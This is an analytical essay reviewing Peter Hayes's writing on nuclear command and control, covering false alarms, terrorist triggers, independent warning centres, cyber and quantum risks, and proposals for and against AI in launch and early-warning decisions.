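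Others have been more sceptical. CSIS's *Mean Tweets*, a summary of early findings from a research project, describes most tweets as "cheap talk" that people interpret according to what they already believe. It also says that social media can cause escalation under some conditions. But a North Korean officer who already expects an American attack would interpret a fake evacuation order as a sign of one. The Stanley Center notes that leaders have not yet faced a high-stakes crisis in this media environment. Hayes has identified a plausible way for a warning to go wrong, but there is not yet evidence of how likely this is.

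### An attack by an unknown party

Leaders could mistake a false alarm for an attack, or blame the wrong party for a terrorist attack. *Non-State Terrorism and Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Hayes 2018) begins with the 1950s idea of catalytic war. American strategists feared that a small nuclear state, by which they meant China, might trick the United States and the Soviet Union into destroying each other. The fear faded in the 1960s as it became clear that either superpower could devastate a state that tried this.

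Hayes thinks a terrorist group is unlikely to start a nuclear war by itself, and he prefers to call its attack a trigger. The attack would matter most if nuclear-armed states were already close to war. Each state would then relax its negative controls and rely more on positive control.

The states in Northeast Asia would start from different positions. Hayes says that North Korea has a simple system that already favours positive control. China probably favours negative control, to keep the weapons in the Communist Party's hands. Russia does too in peacetime but can change very quickly. The United States has a large and fairly resilient system under civilian control. Hayes's diagram shows all four loosening or abandoning negative controls after a terrorist attack.

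Suppose, for example, that a radiological bomb, which scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, goes off at a summit in Seoul during a military crisis. Hayes names such meetings as likely targets, but the other details are hypothetical and only illustrate his reasoning.

1. Investigators cannot say who planted the bomb, and South Korea and the United States suspect the North.
2. The United States moves bombers closer in case it has to respond.
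3. Kim Jong Un fears a strike on himself, sends warheads to missile units, and authorises their commanders to fire if they lose contact with him.
4. American satellites detect the missile units moving. This seems to confirm the suspicion, and some officers argue for striking first.
5. China sees American bombers near its border and raises its own alert. Its nuclear and conventional missiles share communications, so the Americans cannot tell which it is preparing.

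A war could start even if none of these governments wants one. Each gives up some protection against unauthorised use because it fears losing its weapons or its leader, and the others can see only that its forces are becoming more ready to fire. Hayes cites the crisis of August 1976 as one precedent for the region.

Hayes cites a database of 80 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1961 and 2016, of which 32 posed a substantial threat. In 1994 a member of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, made several trips to Moscow with $15 million, hoping to buy a warhead. These cases show that some groups want nuclear weapons and that nuclear sites are real targets. However, attacking a facility is very different from exploding a nuclear weapon, and Hayes accepts that Aum could not realistically have built one. Martha Crenshaw, a scholar of terrorism who commented on his draft, observed that conventional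 attacks seem to serve terrorists well enough.

Some historical evidence supports the claim that states loosen negative controls in a crisis. Hayes notes in the lecture that in October 1962, crews in Montana rushed Minuteman missiles into service without proper certification or launch procedures. But they were responding to a confrontation with a known enemy. No case shows several states loosening their controls because of an attack by an unknown group.

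The rest is conjecture, and Hayes is fairly open about this. He says critics could dispute any of the control profiles in his diagram, and that estimates of 0.1% to 1% for the yearly risk of nuclear war have no objective basis. He also concedes that a terrorist attack might lead states to stand down and hunt for the culprits together, though he thinks this far less likely and gives only intuition as a reason. States that feared a second bomb would have a strong interest in cooperating, so the question seems more open than he suggests.

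The scenario also requires several unlikely things to happen together: a successful attack, a crisis already under way, doubt about who did it, and leaders who respond by escalating. A group might wait for a crisis before attacking, which would make the combination more likely. Even so, the paper is better as a guide to what governments should prepare for than as an estimate of risk. Its more practical proposals, such as better forensic work to trace nuclear material and a regional centre for sharing information, would be useful even if the full scenario never occurred.

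### An independent warning centre

The main safeguard Hayes proposes against false alarms is a warning centre that belongs to no nuclear-armed state. In the February 2018 essay he suggests it could combine data from earthquake monitors, small satellites, the sensors of non-nuclear states, people with smartphones near missile sites and, in time, trained observers in cities. The 2019 policy brief suggests combining the observers' work with general disaster monitoring to give more cities a reason to join. At the workshop, the team on the NATO–Russia crisis proposed a similar body with three tasks: detecting possible launches, checking reports, and sending the same information to every government.

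Such a centre could be very valuable if its errors were independent of those in national systems. In the earlier calculation, two independent alarms raised the estimated chance of an attack to about 50%. If a third source of the same quality reported no launch, the estimate would fall back to about 1%. The benefit could be even larger for North Korea, which has almost nothing to check a rumour against.

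Governments might not trust the centre in the ten minutes that mattered. Russia and China would probably treat people filming their missile bases as spies, and North Korea would not let them in. Observers in cities could not see a missile leave a submarine, the kind of attack that leaves the least time to respond. An attacker could also try to deceive the centre. Hayes warns that fake videos are becoming hard or impossible to distinguish from real ones, so footage from volunteers would need checking against physical sensors. The workshop report cites an earthquake warning system as proof that people can trust a very fast alert, but an earthquake involves no attacker trying to deceive the sensors.

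Another objection is that the centre might help an attacker. The policy brief proposes monitoring the location and emotional state of nuclear commanders, as well as the status of their weapons. A state planning to kill an enemy's leaders before they could respond would find this information very useful. A centre that reported only launches would be safer and easier for governments to accept, though it would tell them less.

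The closest precedent, an American-Russian effort to share data on missile launches, is not encouraging. Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to it in 1998, and American and Russian officers briefly worked side by side in Colorado in case the change of date in 2000 caused computer faults. In June 2000 Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed an agreement for a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. In his 2018 lecture, Hayes describes the centre as dead on arrival and perhaps "moribund". He would replace it with a network of exchanges between pairs of states, including some without nuclear weapons. Two willing governments could then start without waiting for the other seven nuclear-armed states. But the Moscow centre also needed only two governments, and they did not make it work.

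### Officers who doubt

The other safeguard the lecture describes is the judgement of people inside the system. On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the Soviet warning centre near Moscow when the warning system repeatedly reported incoming American missiles. He dismissed the reports as errors. The cause turned out to be sunlight on high clouds, at an unusual angle to the satellites.

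In October 1962, Vasili Arkhipov was a senior officer aboard the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo. According to Hayes, three officers had a vote on whether to fire it at an American aircraft carrier, and Arkhipov voted against.

Hayes also writes that on 28 October 1962 an American missile unit on Okinawa received an authenticated order to fire at targets in China and the Soviet Union, although US forces were not at the highest alert level. Captain William Bassett questioned the order, received it again, and still prevented a launch until an order to stand down arrived. Hayes presents this as fact, but other veterans of the missile units on Okinawa have denied that it happened. The story rests largely on the recollections of one former airman, John Bordne, and should carry much less weight than the Petrov case.

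Petrov doubted information, which was part of his job, and Arkhipov used a vote that the procedure gave him. Only Bassett, if the account is true, held back after receiving a valid order. Hayes asks which norms could justify such a refusal, and points to the laws of war, under which soldiers must not obey a manifestly illegal order. But an officer in a missile silo would rarely know enough about the target or the reasons for the attack to judge whether an order was illegal.

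A government that relies on deterrence would object that refusal weakens positive control. If an enemy believed that many officers would disobey, it might be less afraid to attack. Leaders who feared disobedience might also choose more compliant officers or automate more of the process. And doubt is only useful when the warning is false. Petrov was right to doubt his, but an officer with the same instincts could dismiss a real attack. Such episodes are hard to learn from because they can show either that the safeguards work or that we have been lucky. Sagan calls this the "catch 22 of close calls", a phrase quoted by the Hudson Institute.

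Doubting a warning is easier to defend than refusing an order. Governments can train officers to question data, give them a direct line to the sensors, and protect those who report a suspected error. The officers who ended the 1979 alarm needed a few minutes and a way to check what the radar stations had detected, but they did not have to disobey anyone.

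## What cyber operations, quantum technology and AI could change

In 1979, officers at NORAD determined that a warning was false by contacting the radar stations and trusting their reports. Hackers could falsify such reports, new sensors could make leaders feel they have no time to wait for them, and software could replace the people who request them. Hayes has written at some length about cyberattack, once and speculatively about quantum technology, and very little about AI.

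### Cyberattack and shared networks

Some American nuclear equipment is so old that hackers would struggle to reach it. Hayes notes in his lecture that in 2015 the missile fields still used copper wire and equipment from the 1960s. But in 2014 the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that the military was replacing its fixed lines, which each join two places, with a network based on the internet protocol. Such a network breaks each message into packets, and routers choose a path for each packet. Messages can get round a damaged site, but nuclear orders may share routers and software with much other traffic. Hayes asks whether nuclear orders would always get priority, and how the system would keep them from being confused with conventional orders.

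The equipment may also be compromised before anyone installs it. Hayes cites the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, which warned in 2013 that American military communications contained many foreign-made parts that were counterfeit or carried malicious software. He also quotes Admiral Locklear, the American commander in the Pacific: "We have built cyber on a house of cards." Hayes concludes that attackers could disable much of the system just when leaders need it, and that failures could spread between its conventional and nuclear parts.

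Hayes gives no case of an attack doing this. The closest example in his lecture is from 2010, when a badly installed circuit card caused a launch centre to lose contact with 50 missiles. The episode shows that one fault can cut off many weapons, but not that a hacker could cause such a fault. His remedies are simpler systems, a slower pace, and backups that do not depend on computers.

Participants at the 2019 Stanford workshop had similar worries. Hayes and colleagues report that compromised or badly designed warning software could misdescribe an attack, and that secrecy keeps the Americans who attack foreign networks from sharing what they know with those who defend American ones. Some participants wanted engineers to assume that intruders are already inside.

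### When a secret advantage leads to war

Jon Lindsay, a political scientist then at the University of Toronto, wrote the workshop's paper on the subject, *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (2019). He shares Hayes's concern about complexity but thinks the worst danger has a different source. A state has to show its nuclear weapons to deter anyone, but it has to hide its cyber operations, because a victim who learns of a break-in can repair the damage.

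Suppose a state has 20 missiles, and a rival has secretly broken into the links that carry its launch orders. The rival believes that only two of the missiles would now fly. The first state refuses to back down because it is counting on all 20, and the rival keeps pressing because it expects two. If the rival revealed the break-in, the first state might give way, but it would also fix the links. The rival can therefore use its advantage in a war but not in a negotiation. (The numbers are invented.)

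Lindsay calls this the "cyber commitment problem" and ranks it the most dangerous of 21 ways cyber operations could lead to nuclear escalation. Both sides can reason clearly from what they know and still choose war, whereas most of the other ways require someone to panic, misread a signal or make a mistake.

In another of the 21, a state breaks into a rival's command network and plants software solely to learn how the network works. The rival finds the software but cannot tell whether it was meant for spying or sabotage. If this happens during a crisis, the rival may assume an attack is coming.

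Lindsay gives some evidence that governments want these capabilities. A Cold War American programme called Canopy Wing aimed to disrupt Soviet command electronically, and the United States has reportedly interfered with North Korean missiles. But he stresses how hard such operations are. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli software that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, took years to prepare, and an operational nuclear command system would be a harder target. He therefore expects attempts mainly from other nuclear powers. He rates the United States and North Korea among the most dangerous pairs, because the United States has strong cyber forces and North Korea has a small arsenal and weak defences. These ratings are his own judgement, and he considers all 21 scenarios very unlikely.

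Hayes's framework of complexity and tight coupling does not cover the commitment problem well, because the danger comes from one side knowing something the other does not. His remedy still helps, because a rival that knows about a backup it cannot hack will be less confident in its break-in and have less reason to gamble on it.

### Quantum technology

In *Nuclear Command-and-Control in the Quantum Era*, Hayes (2018) considers quantum technologies, which use the behaviour of atoms and particles to compute, communicate and measure. He calls his forecasts "guesstimates" and makes them on the assumption that nothing else changes.

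Hayes's most urgent concern is that quantum technology could soon threaten the codes that authenticate nuclear orders and those that unlock the weapons in all nine nuclear-armed states. The richest states might rebuild their communications with quantum encryption, which can reveal an eavesdropper because measuring the particles it uses disturbs them. Poorer states might be unable to do this, and would have to worry that a rival could read or disrupt their orders.

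This treats all codes alike, but quantum computers mainly threaten public-key encryption, which lets two parties communicate secretly without having already shared a key. It relies on problems such as factoring very large numbers, which a big enough quantum computer could solve quickly. If both ends already share a secret key, the best known general quantum attack only halves the key's effective length, so a 256-bit key would still be about as strong as a 128-bit key is against an ordinary computer. Nuclear forces that distribute their codes in advance are probably less exposed than most internet users, though moving to internet-style networks could increase their exposure.

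Since 2018, the prospect of quantum computers breaking current encryption has come closer, and defences against them have also advanced. In August 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, published its first encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. In May 2025 Craig Gidney of Google estimated that a quantum computer with fewer than a million imperfect qubits, its basic units, could break a widely used type of public key in under a week. In 2019 he had estimated that this would take 20 million. At the start of 2026 no publicly known machine was close to either figure.

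Hayes also expects quantum sensors to expose submarines and underground command centres. The range at which they could detect a submarine is severely limited, because its magnetic field weakens with roughly the cube of the distance. A sensor has to be about a thousand times more sensitive to detect a submarine from ten times as far away. It also has to separate that faint signal from the natural magnetism of the sea and the Earth. Better sensors could help a navy that already knows roughly where to look, but searching a whole ocean is much harder.

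Hayes writes that if sensors did expose these sites, leaders might have seconds to decide instead of the minutes they have now. This does not follow directly, because detecting a submarine does not shorten a missile's flight time. But exposure would lower a government's confidence that its weapons could survive a first strike. A government without that confidence might plan to fire at the first warning, and that plan would create the pressure to decide in seconds.

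Hayes is more tentative about other effects. Navigation without satellites could help conventional forces get through air defences. That might lead the defender to use nuclear weapons earlier, or let the attacker put off using its own. More detailed maps of the Earth's magnetism could make long-range missiles more accurate, which might encourage a first strike or strengthen deterrence. He says the net effects are unknown and "purely speculative". In his most far-reaching scenario, swarms of tiny, precise weapons make nuclear arms obsolete, but he gives no evidence that anyone could build the swarms.

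One hopeful forecast is that quantum communication might assure governments that a message from an independent warning centre was genuine and unaltered. But it would protect the message only in transit, so if someone had fooled the centre's sensors, governments would still receive a false report. Ordinary digital signatures, updated to resist quantum computers, can already show who sent a message and whether anyone changed it.

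### What Hayes wrote about AI

Hayes's clearest statement on AI is a single clause in the quantum essay. He writes that when there are only seconds to decide, "artificial intelligence systems may substitute for humans whose brains are too slow" to process the data. He predicts this but does not recommend it. His lecture outline covers AI and quantum technology together in one line. In his opening talk at Stanford, printed with the synthesis report, he says only that people are beginning to understand what AI, quantum and cyber technologies might do to NC3.

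In 2015 Hayes warned that users may misread sensor data if they do not know the context in which it was collected, and that both algorithms and people can distort the data before it reaches them.

According to Hayes and colleagues, the workshop participants warned repeatedly against exaggerated claims for AI and expected people to keep some role for the foreseeable future. They noted that hardly anyone had tested machine learning outside controlled settings, where it could behave unpredictably. They also thought that China might adopt AI eagerly without a clear sense of its weaknesses. The workshop took place in January 2019, well before large language models came into wide use.

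In Russia, machines were already doing the work that Hayes expected them to take over. Algorithms interpreted data from the warning sensors, and the person monitoring them rarely needed to correct the result.

### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

Later in 2019, Curtis McGiffin, who had contributed a paper to the Stanford workshop, and Adam Lowther shared the worry about time but drew a very different conclusion. As Andersen recounts in *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, they argued that because presidents had less and less time to decide, the United States should have an AI that could make launch decisions itself. The nickname for such an AI, "dead hand", comes from a Soviet system designed to retaliate even if an attack had killed the country's leaders.

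The idea has some logic, because if retaliation is certain, an enemy gains little by killing the president, and the president has less reason to fire early on an uncertain warning. But the machine would also have to be right about whether an attack was happening. In the earlier example, a single alarm on an ordinary day was real about 1% of the time. If AI cut the rate of false alarms from 1% to 0.1%, an alarm would be real about 9% of the time. That is a large improvement for an officer who can check the alarm, but a machine that fired on it would start a war by mistake about ten times out of eleven.

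Designers could require more evidence, such as several nuclear explosions on American soil, before the machine could fire. That would make a mistake much less likely, but it would also remove most of the need for speed. American submarines at sea can already retaliate after such an attack, provided someone with authority survives to give the order. Lindsay points out that hackers could also disable an automatic launch system or set it off.

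Short decision times are not new, since submarines could already strike within minutes during the Cold War. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* says the time for checking an alert and deciding is now the shortest since then, and attributes this to Russia's hypersonic missiles and anti-satellite weapons. The United States could still plan to wait, as Davis proposes. Automation would most tempt the states that cannot safely wait.

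### Rules about launch decisions

The United States and China officially reject fully automatic launch. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees this as a sign of a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a launch. The agreement was a political statement with no means of checking compliance.

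*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, published by AI Frontiers, says that section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. It also notes that there are no data from real nuclear wars on which to train an AI system, and argues that using nuclear weapons will always be a political decision.

That may be right about the final order, but Hayes's worry starts earlier, with the people who process warnings. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, describes the Biden–Xi agreement as a response to the fear that leaders would hand the decision to a machine. A government could honour the agreement while using software to select the sensor readings the president saw, estimate the likelihood of an attack, and choose which responses to offer.

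The five largest nuclear powers already use AI to detect threats and select targets, according to Waslekar (2025) in *A nuclear war started by AI sounds like sci-fiction. It isn’t*, who therefore calls their assurances about human control true but misleading. The Arms Control Association's *‘Skynet’ Revisited* predicts that people will keep the final authority while machines assess the enemy's intentions and narrow the president's options.

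In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" covers warning and advice, but having a human involved does not ensure that the person has the time or data to disagree with the software.

Banning AI from early warning would also mean giving up possible benefits. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024), Michael Depp and Paul Scharre argue that AI could lower the risk of nuclear war by improving early warning and making retaliatory forces more resilient, though it could be disastrous if militaries use it badly. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, likewise thinks AI in early warning could help prevent escalation, provided governments understand the risks better. Lin (2025),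 in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, sees benefits in maintenance and planning but warns that some risks are inherent in machine learning.

A second alarm is much stronger evidence of an attack if it is independent of the first. With the lower false-alarm rate of 0.1%, two independent alarms would make an attack about 99% likely. If the same AI model interpreted both the satellite and the radar data, one flaw could produce both alarms, and the likelihood could be as low as 9%. An officer with two matching alarms would not know which figure applied. A rule that required separate software for each type of sensor and let officers see the original data would therefore address Hayes's worry better than another promise about who gives the final order.

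### A code of conduct for nuclear command

Hayes's broadest proposal is a global code of conduct for NC3, which he sets out in nine rules near the end of his lecture. He models it on the Hague Code of Conduct of 2002, a voluntary agreement on ballistic missiles. The table pairs each rule with the technologies it would affect.

| Rule | Effect on cyber, quantum and AI risks |
|---|---|
| Do not target another nuclear-armed state's high command | Eases the fear that sensors will expose leaders' bunkers |
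| Do not put nuclear weapons beside your own command posts or warning sites | Little direct effect |
| Do not share communications between nuclear and conventional forces | Limits the spread of a cyberattack |
| Use dedicated nuclear communications wherever possible | Limits the spread of a cyberattack |
| Do not interfere with the satellites and other sensors states use to monitor each other | Covers cyberattacks on warning sensors |
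| Do not attack the computers and communications those sensors rely on | Covers cyberattacks on warning networks |
| Do not take countermeasures that reduce decision time | Discourages automatic responses to new sensors |
| Name a legitimate and accountable authority over all nuclear forces | Keeps responsibility with people |
| Require two people for every launch decision and every step in carrying it out | Rules out a fully automatic launch |

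The rules deal with cyberattack better than with AI. None of them covers software that interprets warnings or advises leaders, unless the software shortens the time available to decide. They also leave out spying, although Lindsay shows that a victim may mistake it for preparation for an attack. The last rule would require a large change in the United States, where the president alone can order a strike.

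Verification is the most obvious problem, because inspectors cannot search every computer in a rival's intelligence agency the way they can count missile silos. Lindsay thinks promises to limit cyber operations inherently lack credibility, because such operations depend on deception and a state that planned to cheat would gladly sign. Lin points to similar trouble verifying limits on AI. A government could let inspectors examine its warning software, then install a different version after they left.

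Governments also have reasons to oppose some of these rules. A military that plans to limit the damage from a nuclear war will want to be able to attack the enemy's command system. Separate communications also cost more. The rule against interfering with monitoring satellites builds on a commitment in American and Russian arms treaties, but the last of these, New START, expired in February 2026. The Hague Code offers only modest encouragement. Hayes told the Stanford workshop that 138 states had joined it, but China, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan had not.

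Several of the rules would make a government's own forces safer even if no rival adopted them: separate communications, a second person at each step, and weapons stored away from command posts. Other measures would need some cooperation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), a study for the US State Department, proposes confidence-building measures for AI in NC3. The promise not to break into a rival's warning and command networks would do the most to reduce the danger Lindsay describes, but nobody knows how to verify it.
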